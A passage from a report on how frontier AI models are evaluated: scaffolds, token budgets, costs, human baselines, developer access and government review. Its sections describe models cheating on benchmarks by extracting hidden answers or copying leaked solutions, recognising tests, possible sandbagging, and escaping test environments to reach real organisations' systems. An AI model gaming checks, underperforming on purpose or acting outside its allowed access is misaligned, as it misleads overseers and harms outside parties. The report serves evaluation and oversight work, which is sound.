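| Productivity experiments | How much working time AI saves or costs | Volunteers hold back suitable tasks or work on several at once | Whoever runs the experiment |

Outsiders can experiment only with models they can use, and by the time they have results, developers may be using stronger models internally. Loss and work records can cover those newer models without delay, but a developer decides which figures to publish and when. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the losses of OpenAI's models gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

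Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others and to keep working with outside evaluators. An evaluator with access to a model straight after pretraining could check its loss fairly easily by running it on fresh text that the evaluator chose. Checking work records would take much longer, because someone would have to read a sample of the tasks, judge how long each would take a person, and decide whether the agent had finished it.

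## Getting a score that can be trusted

The way evaluators run a model can change its score enormously. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, a different set-up raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Scores can also be too high, because agents sometimes get credit for tasks they haven't done. So besides using a hard test, evaluators have to find a set-up that gets the model's best performance and check that it completed the tasks it got credit for.

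### Scaffolds and repeated attempts

Elicitation involves choosing a scaffold, the tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and how much compute it may use. A more elaborate scaffold doesn't always help. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. When METR resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, or about half the time. GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. One likely reason is that people usually supervise these products, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

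The number of attempts matters more. A model that solves a task in 20% of its attempts has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. The 67% figure is the right one for an attacker who needs to succeed only once and can see when an attack has worked, while the 20% figure is right for someone who has to rely on the first answer.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), let models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, later submissions raised scores by 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they weren't. Even the 9-point gain is generous, because a model got credit if any of its answers was correct. A programmer can get similar feedback by running the code, but someone with an unanswered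 expert question usually has nobody to check the model's answers.

### What a larger budget reveals

Testers usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the best models' 80% time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the institute raised that limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens on a set of short hacking exercises.

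Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts them off first. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 289 software and hacking tasks. Agents used thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute and millions on hour-long tasks, and the trend implies billions for a week of work. One of AISI's simulated networks would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a low limit, a failure on such a task may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens.

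The token limit also affects how fast models appear to improve. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so for models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the lower limit, as AISI estimated earlier, it doubles about every 2.9 months at the higher limit.

Other tests respond very differently. McFadyen and colleagues raised the limits on five public benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Because the increases varied in size, the last column divides each gain by the number of times the budget doubled:

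| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

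Terminal-Bench gained little only because its usual budget was already close to the new limit. FrontierMath's gain of 11.7 points is very uncertain, since the study used only 12 of the problems and the gain amounts to less than one and a half problems per model. HealthBench scores hardly changed with a budget 625 times as large.

Testers also can't assume that a larger budget will help. When METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, the time horizon barely changed. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes, but agents can often do this in METR's software tasks too. Opus 4.5 may have been less able to use a large budget than later models. Testers have to measure the effect of a larger budget for each model and each kind of task.

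### Testers who can afford less

A tester limited to 2.5 million tokens per task would report a hacking horizon of about 2 hours for a model whose developer measures 14 hours. The difference is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the rate AISI measured under that token limit. The tester's figure is still a sound lower bound, but it doesn't prove that the model can't complete longer tasks.

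That matters when a safety framework depends on a threshold. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the testing lab Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A single run at the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average, though a full evaluation needs many tasks and repeats. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last.

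A tester with little money can at least show whether the token limit affected the result. Each run records how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded, so the tester can plot success against budget without paying for more runs. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound. If the curve flattened well before the limit, a larger budget probably wouldn't change much, although a different scaffold might. AISI is also developing ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but these predictions are least reliable for tasks that no cheap run has solved.

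Low-budget results are useful because they show what someone with little money could do with a model, but a government worried about well-funded attackers needs high-budget results.

### Passing without doing the task

Too small a budget makes a model look weaker than it is, while exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task can make it look much stronger. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

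METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because that left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or roughly 20 months of progress at the doubling time METR measured in January.

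None of these methods is right for every purpose. When an agent cheats on a 20-hour task, counting the run as a failure understates its ability if it could have done the task properly, and counting it as a success overstates its ability if it couldn't. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for a customer who wants to know how often the agent does the work as asked. It is a poor basis for an upper bound on ability, because a model that cheats wherever it can may look less able than it is.

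METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, rather than on the long tasks that were supposed to provide the evidence.

### Finding the runs that cheated

A scoring program checks only the result, so evaluators also have to read the record of how the agent reached it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes using a language model to read the full record of each run and flag actions that break the rules. Staff then review transcripts by hand before AISI publishes a result. Every model AISI checked this way tried to cheat in some of AISI's hacking tests, but more capable models did not consistently try more often. AISI treats its counts as minimums because the monitoring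 model can miss cases.

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. The models did not always admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, therefore counts an attempt to cheat only if the agent's commands show that purpose. Language models read every run, and people check each finding. This makes the counts easier to defend, though they leave out ambiguous cases.

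In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. One language model judged whether each run contained a violation, and a second tried to overturn the verdict. If they disagreed, a third model decided. To confirm a violation, the judges needed evidence showing what the agent had exploited, that it had done so knowingly, and that the exploit was relevant to its score. The system reached the same verdict as two human reviewers on all 31 test cases where the reviewers agreed. The reviewers disagreed on another eight, so the hardest cases are still a matter of judgement.

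The most common violation was to copy a published solution that the benchmark's builders had accidentally left in a project's version history. On 49 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, Luo and colleagues confirmed violations on 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% for Claude Fable 5. The rate then fell sharply for the next models. Subtracting the tasks with a violation from all the tasks each model passed changes the comparison:

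| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a confirmed violation | Tasks passed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 96 |

In both pairs, the older model passed more tasks, but the newer one passed far more without a violation. A leaderboard that counted every pass would have ranked the older model higher on these tasks, which is the wrong order if the score is meant to measure honest work. Fable 5 might have solved some of the 36 tasks properly if it had found nothing to copy. The fall in violations doesn't prove that the newer models are better behaved, because the runs differed in whether agents could reach the version history and the internet. The Anthropic and OpenAI rows cover different tasks, so they can't show which company's models are better.

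Repairing a task can be harder than finding the fault. Luo and colleagues blocked access to the version history in one task and confirmed that the recorded exploit no longer worked. But when they ran new agents on the task, an agent found a second copy of the protected material in one of seven attempts. In another case, three models passed a robot-modelling task by downloading an existing description of the robot. After the researchers cut off the internet, only Fable 5 passed, once in three attempts.

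### Models that recognise a test

Reading the transcripts helps less when a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 413 records of tests and 333 of ordinary use. For each record, a model answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test, and the record's score was the share of answers pointing to a test.

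The resulting AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These figures depend partly on the material, because models were less likely to mistake a real conversation for a test if a Claude model had written the replies. Li and colleagues had to correct for this.

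They asked the models directly, so the results don't show how often a model reasons unprompted about whether it is being tested, or whether it then acts differently. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research in which suppressing models' reasoning about being tested made them act covertly more often. The size of the effect may depend on the model and the behaviour.

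Models that recognise they are being tested most undermine tests of conduct, which measure what a model chooses to do. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment for this reason.

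Tests of ability are less affected by a model knowing that it is being tested. Knowing that a mathematics problem comes from a test does not help a model solve it, unless the model uses that knowledge to look for the answer. A success is therefore still good evidence of ability once evaluators have ruled out cheating and contamination. A failure is weaker evidence of inability, because a model could underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. According to the news site Forkast, when GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out the purpose of one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, it was completely wrong in about 70% of samples. Wrong guesses make deliberate gaming less effective, but they don't make the score more accurate. Evaluators rely on failures to set upper bounds on ability, so even a small amount of sandbagging would make those bounds less reliable.

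### Keeping tests away from real systems

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests and reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

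Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious. In all four cases, the model was told it had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected by mistake. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to their surroundings as a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

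The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models always correctly stated first that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on real systems. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this serious, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

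Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. OpenAI's case shows that models can also escape from an environment meant to be isolated. In a separate incident that AISI reported on 4 August, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

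Evaluators need secure test environments and people who can monitor them. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet security conditions before they run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking. This rule is sensible, but it means small evaluators need more in place before they can start. Cutting a model off from the internet also makes some tests less realistic. A real attacker would have internet access, so a model that fails in a sealed environment might succeed outside it.

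## What evaluations cost in money, experts and time

Besides a secure test environment, evaluators have to pay for writing the tasks, timing people on them, running the models and checking the results. They can reuse the tasks and human times for new models while the test is still hard enough, but they have to pay again to run each model and check its results.

### Building the tasks

The METR staff member recalls in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* that GPQA cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, an average of $200 for each of the 2,500 questions it kept, not counting the cost of staff and reviewers. The host of Epoch AI's podcast speaks of spending millions of dollars on new benchmarks. Tom Adamczewski guesses that GDPval, OpenAI's set of self-contained office tasks, also cost millions.

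Hacking tests need more expensive material. Harder ones avoid contamination by using zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about yet. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A test with 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million, and EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. A flaw also starts to lose its value as a test once the maker publishes a fix.

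One frontier AI company told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but a test made of flaws a model has already found leaves no room to measure improvement in that model. The search would also involve real systems, which evaluators are trying to avoid.

### Paying people to do the tasks

METR's rates for the people it times have varied. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an advertisement apparently from early 2025, offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour, and possibly more for very skilled people. Applicants had to do well on a sample task but did not strictly need formal credentials. Lee gives METR's minimum rate in 2026 as $50 an hour. The METR staff member's estimate of a million dollars for 3,200 hours implies about $310 an hour.

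At the advertised rates, the 2,529 hours of attempts behind METR's original chart would have cost $253,000 without bonuses and at most about $632,000 with them. Longer tasks cost far more. Suppose METR wants thirty tasks of 200 hours, times three people on each and pays $275 an hour:

- one task: 3 × 200 × $275 = $165,000
- thirty tasks: 30 × $165,000 = $4.95 million

The work would take 18,000 hours, about seven times as many as the original study. If the longest tasks also have to double in length every 3.6 months to keep up with the best models, their length doubles 3.3 times a year. The cost of timing people then grows about tenfold a year:

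| Task length | Three baselines of one task | Thirty such tasks | Time one person needs, at 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $6,600 | $198,000 | 1 day |
| 40 hours | $33,000 | $990,000 | 1 week |
| 200 hours | $165,000 | $4.95 million | 5 weeks |
| 2,000 hours | $1.65 million | $49.5 million | 50 weeks |

The growth rate depends mostly on how quickly horizons double. If they doubled every seven months, as in METR's original estimate, costs would grow only about 3.3-fold a year. Lower pay would offset rising costs only briefly. At $100 an hour, the thirty 200-hour tasks would cost $1.8 million, but if costs grew tenfold a year, the bill would return to $4.95 million in a little over five months.

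The calculation also assumes that every attempt succeeds. METR uses only successful attempts to set a task's length. If one in three attempts fails and failed attempts take as long as successful ones, METR needs an average of 4.5 attempts to get three successes, which raises the cost by half.

Timing three people per task is the easiest assumption to relax. Judging by ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, skilled people's times on the same task typically differ by a factor of about 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. With three baselines for each of the thirty tasks, the random error in the average task length is roughly 1.2/√90 = 0.13 doublings, or 9%. With one baseline per task, it is 1.2/√30 = 0.22 doublings, or 16%. Timing one person per task saves $3.3 million, and the extra error is small compared with the uncertainty already in METR's estimates for strong models. The main drawback is that a single attempt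 makes it hard to spot a faulty task or an unusually fast person.

METR has less room to cut the number of tasks. Joel Becker, who works there, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from the 14.5 hours he remembered to about 8 or 20. An evaluator with money for 30 baselines should therefore time one person on each of 30 tasks rather than three people on each of 10.

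### Running models and checking the results

Runs on short tasks are cheap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used an updated version of the same data and put the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. The average is nearly twice as high, because a few combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are very expensive.

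According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), running a frontier model once through GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, can cost $2,829 before any savings from reusing text the model has already processed. The same article cites a $22,000 comparison of agent set-ups in which the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. A tester who picks a set-up without checking its cost could easily waste most of the budget.

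Published costs are not always comparable. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated a leaderboard's costs from token counts because inconsistent accounting distorted comparisons between agents.

On longer tasks, scoring adds a large cost. A single evaluation on PaperBench, which tests whether agents can reproduce AI research papers, costs about $9,500, including the language model that marks the work. Testing six models three times each therefore costs more than $150,000. These figures come from the EvalEval Coalition, as reported in *Real cost of AI agent evaluation*, an article by the vendor ContextQA. The article adds that a judge model can cost more to run than the agent it marks. Adamczewski says that a test consisting of one very large piece of work might cost tens of thousands of dollars to run.

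Human review can cost as much as the runs. The UK's AI Security Institute reported an average cost of $10 for runs with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that rate, METR's usual 1,000 runs would cost about $10,000. If METR's software flags a tenth of them and two people each spend half an hour on every flagged run, the review would take 100 hours and cost another $10,000 at $100 an hour.

Running the agents could soon cost about as much as the human baselines. The institute's trend implies that agents will need billions of tokens for a week of work. At the institute's price per token, a run of 5 billion tokens would cost at least $1,000, so six runs on each of thirty tasks would cost at least $180,000 per model. If the $4.95 million set of baselines is used for 20 models before the test becomes too easy, the baselines cost about $248,000 per model.

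Falling prices will offset only part of this. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A much cheaper model can therefore match last year's best result, but evaluating the newest frontier model requires running that model, whatever it costs.

Some ways to save money on scoring have almost no effect on accuracy. A judge model processes the same instructions before every answer it marks, and it can reuse that processing if the instructions come first in the prompt. Microsoft's *Making evaluations cost-efficient* describes how the company rearranged its judge prompts for agent evaluations, raising the reused share of the prompt text from under 1% to about 70%. If reused text costs a tenth of the normal price, the bill for the judge's prompts falls by nearly two-thirds. The evaluator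 only has to check that the rearranged prompts still give the same marks.

### Testing with fewer tasks

Evaluators can also skip the tasks that give the least information about a model. Under the kind of curve that METR and Epoch AI use, the information from one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%, so ten tasks at 50% give as much information as about 28 at 90% or 250 at 99%. An adaptive test therefore starts with a task of medium difficulty, then gives a harder one after a success and an easier one after a failure.

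Shrinking a benchmark saves much more on exam questions than on agent tasks. According to daily.dev's summary of *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, testers can shrink exam-style benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models correctly, but agent benchmarks only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. A hundredfold cut to a 14,000-question exam leaves 140 questions, while a threefold cut to a 100-task agent benchmark leaves only about 33 tasks.

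Even the exam result applies mainly to models whose scores clearly differ. A model that scores 80% on 100 randomly chosen questions has a standard error of 4 points. Choosing questions by difficulty reduces the error, but a short test still can't tell apart models whose scores differ by a point or two.

Benchmarks that require training a new model hardly shrink. The Hugging Face article gives the example of The Well, a scientific machine-learning benchmark on which evaluating one new model design takes about 960 hours, or 40 days, on a single H100 processor.

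Testers also need results from earlier agents to choose agent tasks by difficulty, but these results are scarce. The leaderboard benchmarks in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* each had results from only 13 to 38 agents and used two scaffolds. A task that looks hard with those scaffolds may be easy with a different one.

A reduced test can leave out the evidence that matters for safety decisions. Tasks that every model fails don't help rank models, so a method designed to preserve rankings will drop them first. But those tasks are needed to set an upper bound on a model's capability. An evaluator who needs that bound should save money by running fewer easy tasks instead.

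Dropping the easy tasks saves little where costs are highest. If a collection has 100 tasks of one hour and 20 tasks of 20 hours, dropping all the one-hour tasks removes 83% of the tasks but only 20% of the human hours. Repeated runs can also quickly erase the savings. According to daily.dev, a statistically credible evaluation with repeats can cost eight or more times as much as a single run, which outweighs even a 3.5-fold cut in tasks.

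### Sharing software, results and computing

Many evaluators can share the programs that start the agents, record their actions and collect their scores. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built shared software that cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by running tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once. It also removed common bugs that each team would otherwise have had to find. Inspect, the open-source software from the UK's AI Security Institute, serves a similar purpose for METR and others.

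Changing evaluation software also adds work. METR's switch in January 2026 changed some models' time horizons by about a third, so METR had to retest older models to keep its chart consistent. When evaluators share software, a fault in it can affect all their results at once.

Sharing results can save the whole cost of a run. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues published their agents' full logs, and both *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* and *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* analysed the leaderboard's data without paying for the runs. The second study used 58,197 records of agents attempting tasks. The EvalEval Coalition's project Every Eval Ever aims to make such sharing routine. If five groups each planned the same $40,000 set of tests, sharing one set would save them $160,000 in total. They would lose the independent repeats that might have exposed an error, so spending a small part of the savings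 on rerunning a sample would be sensible.

Developers can also give evaluators free computing credit. This could cover the full cost of a test like the leaderboard's, but it doesn't pay for task writers or human baselines. In the example with $248,000 of baselines per model, credit would save about 4% of the total if the runs cost $10,000, and about 42% if they cost $180,000. Credit will therefore matter more as longer tasks make runs more expensive. It also makes evaluators more dependent on the companies they assess, and a developer could stop giving it after an unwelcome result.

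### Estimating human times instead of measuring them

An expert can estimate a task's length in a small fraction of the time needed to do the task. METR already relies on such estimates for most of its long tasks, and ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that the added uncertainty barely affects doubling times at current task lengths. The reanalysis can't show how good estimates will be for tasks that take months, since experts will have few completed examples to compare those tasks with.

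A language model can supply the estimates even more cheaply. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used human times estimated by a language model and found that a single curve fitted the horizons of models from June 2023 to February 2026 well. This is good support for using cheap estimates to follow a trend, but the resulting hours are not comparable with METR's. The WeirdML estimates are for a typical AI researcher working without AI, whereas METR let the people it timed on RE-Bench, one of its task collections, use language models. That help shortens the human times and therefore METR's horizons.

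A different kind of study avoids full-length baselines. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model (trains it further for a particular purpose). Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

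With an eight-hour limit, each participant in such a study costs $800 at $100 an hour. This need not grow as models improve, so the tenfold yearly growth no longer enters the calculation. The study measures how much more one model helps people than another does, but it cannot show how long a task either model could complete alone, which is METR's usual scale. The pilot also covered only one task.

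### Whether money is the limit

Greg Burnham suggests comparing the benchmarking budget with AI companies' revenue. Timing people on thirty 200-hour tasks would cost $4.95 million, or about 0.05% of a company's annual revenue of $10 billion. A year later, the cost would be ten times higher, or about 0.5% of that revenue. A developer would spend $4.95 million on computing for one researcher's agents in about seven months, at the reported maximum of $23,000 a day.

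Money is an obstacle outside the largest companies. A university group needs more than $150,000, excluding staff, to compare six models on PaperBench. The Hugging Face article argues that costs now change who can evaluate AI. daily.dev's summary goes further, saying that only frontier developers can afford rigorous evaluation. This is close to true for repeated runs of long agent tasks, but too strong for exam-style tests, which a small group can cut to a few hundred questions.

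More money alone would not be enough to get human baselines, because suitable people are scarce. METR has no measured human time for 26 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours. Timing three people on each of the 26 would take 624 to 2,340 hours. At $100 an hour, this would cost $62,400 to $234,000 before bonuses, less than the original baselines cost. METR may have had better uses for the money, but the sum is small enough to suggest that finding people was a large part of the difficulty.

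A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* writes that even the incomplete baselines for METR's main task collections took several researcher-years. The 2025 advertisement asked people for at least 16 hours of work, less than a tenth of one 200-hour task. Lee expects many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take on tasks lasting weeks. Programmers who rely on AI for most of their work may also refuse to work without it for that long, as some volunteers did in METR's productivity trials.

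If METR could find 90 people, it could finish three baselines of each of the thirty 200-hour tasks in five weeks, but with only ten people it would need 45 weeks. At the current rate, models' time horizon would grow by about 25% in five weeks and more than sevenfold in 45.

Calendar time limits evaluations, even with unlimited money and plenty of volunteers. The best models' horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and in that time a person working 40 hours a week can put in about 620 hours. If a task takes longer than that, the horizon will double before anyone can finish a single baseline. On the current trend, the horizon will reach 620 hours near the end of 2027. Test builders will face this problem earlier because they need tasks well beyond the horizon, and from then on they will have to estimate human times or measure progress in some other way.

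Building tasks also takes time, though extra staff can speed it up. The teams are small. METR's November update lists 11 contributors, and MirrorCode had one main engineer. Adamczewski would have liked more engineers on MirrorCode, but is unsure whether growing a 20-person team to 50 or 100 would help as much. Burnham advises releasing a few hard sample tasks early and building more only if models fail them. If models solve the samples, the evaluator loses what was spent on them but avoids spending six months on a test that is already too easy.

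Time is the resource that evaluators control least when they test models before release. Some told Axios that developers now give them days instead of weeks, often through a connection with a usage cap that they share with other testers. At a hypothetical cap of a million tokens a minute, a thousand runs of 50 million tokens each would take about 35 days, regardless of the evaluator's budget.

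## Who may test which models, and who holds the tests

Developers can set short deadlines for outside testing because they usually decide whether outsiders can test an unreleased model. The access they grant limits which questions an evaluator can answer. Some developers also see or own the tests that outsiders use, which affects how far anyone can trust the scores.

### From public use to work inside the company

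Outside testers have roughly five levels of access:

| Access | Who has it | Usual terms | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use after release | Anyone | Safeguards on, developer's usage rules apply | What can ordinary users do with the model? |
| Short access before release | Evaluators the developer chooses, including government institutes | Voluntary, for days or weeks | Is the new model much more capable than the last one? |
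| Access without safeguards, or with visible reasoning | A few trusted evaluators | Confidentiality and security conditions | What could the model do for someone who got around its safeguards? Did it cheat? |
| Access to internal models | METR, at four companies | Each company decides which private evidence METR may publish | How capable are the models the company keeps to itself? |
| Work inside the company | METR, at Anthropic | Agreed case by case | Are the company's own tests and security sound? |

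Testing a released model needs no special permission, but safeguards can hide what the model is able to do. If a model could answer 80% of a set of dangerous biology questions but refuses half of them, a public tester will record a score of about 40%. That score is a fair measure of what an ordinary user can get from the model, but it understates what someone who gets around the safeguards could get. To measure that risk, an evaluator needs a version of the model without safeguards.

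Visible reasoning, the text a model writes while it works out an answer, helps evaluators notice that a model cheated or recognised a test. METR could read this reasoning when it tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, in early 2026. The report considers whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside a company, whether they might try, and whether they would get the opportunity. Tests of public models can't settle these questions, because outsiders don't know which systems a company's internal models can reach.

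METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could publish, but they had no editorial control over the public report. These terms let METR state its own conclusions, but if a company withholds the evidence behind one, readers have to take METR's word for it.

### Days instead of weeks

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that testers face short deadlines, capped connections and expensive benchmarks because companies give access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. METR receives free tokens from developers, which it uses for research as well as evaluations.

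The few published testing periods fit testers' complaint that they now get days instead of weeks. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5 in 2025 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. These figures don't establish a trend, because SecureBio's tests may take less time than METR's. But eight days would be tight for METR, whose full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

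Results also have to arrive while the developer can still act on them. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Six days is enough time to postpone a launch, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again.

Evaluators' dependence on developers for access could affect what they publish, even if no developer ever threatens them. An evaluator that expects to need access to the next model has a reason to word its criticism gently. Readers then can't easily tell whether a report is mild because the model is safe or because the evaluator is being cautious.

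### Governments as testers

Governments have more influence than a non-profit, but even the UK's AI Security Institute can test unreleased models only with developers' permission. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to repair the safeguards that stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI said outside testers in its own programme had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious workaround they had verified. But the institute could not properly run the tests it needed "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration."

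Transformer concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model is safe. That is a reasonable complaint about the repaired safeguards, because OpenAI organised the supporting tests and reported the results. The complaint applies less to the model's abilities, which evaluators can measure on earlier versions as long as further training doesn't change those abilities much.

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order gives officials no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The administration finished the framework around 1 August but has not published it, so outsiders have learned much of what they know from people who have seen it or discussed it with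 officials.

*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the White House framework covers closed American models whose benchmark scores show state-of-the-art hacking ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not. Ramkumar's sources warned that companies and officials could disagree about what counts as state of the art. Such disagreements are more likely because hacking benchmarks are saturated.

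The framework exempts American open-weight models, although nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Epoch AI estimates that these models are six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, which makes the exemption less worrying because officials will often have tested a closed model of similar ability first. But officials still won't know what a particular open model can do, or how well its safeguards survive when users modify it.

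Taking part is less voluntary than the name suggests. Ramkumar reports that executives consider it risky to skip the review, especially if someone finds a safety problem after release. OpenAI delayed its latest models while officials completed the framework, and Anthropic had already had to shut down two versions of Mythos. CNBC's reporting, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), adds that the government had begun deciding which companies could use new models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That description seems fair if companies don't feel free to refuse.

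### What the US administration has not disclosed

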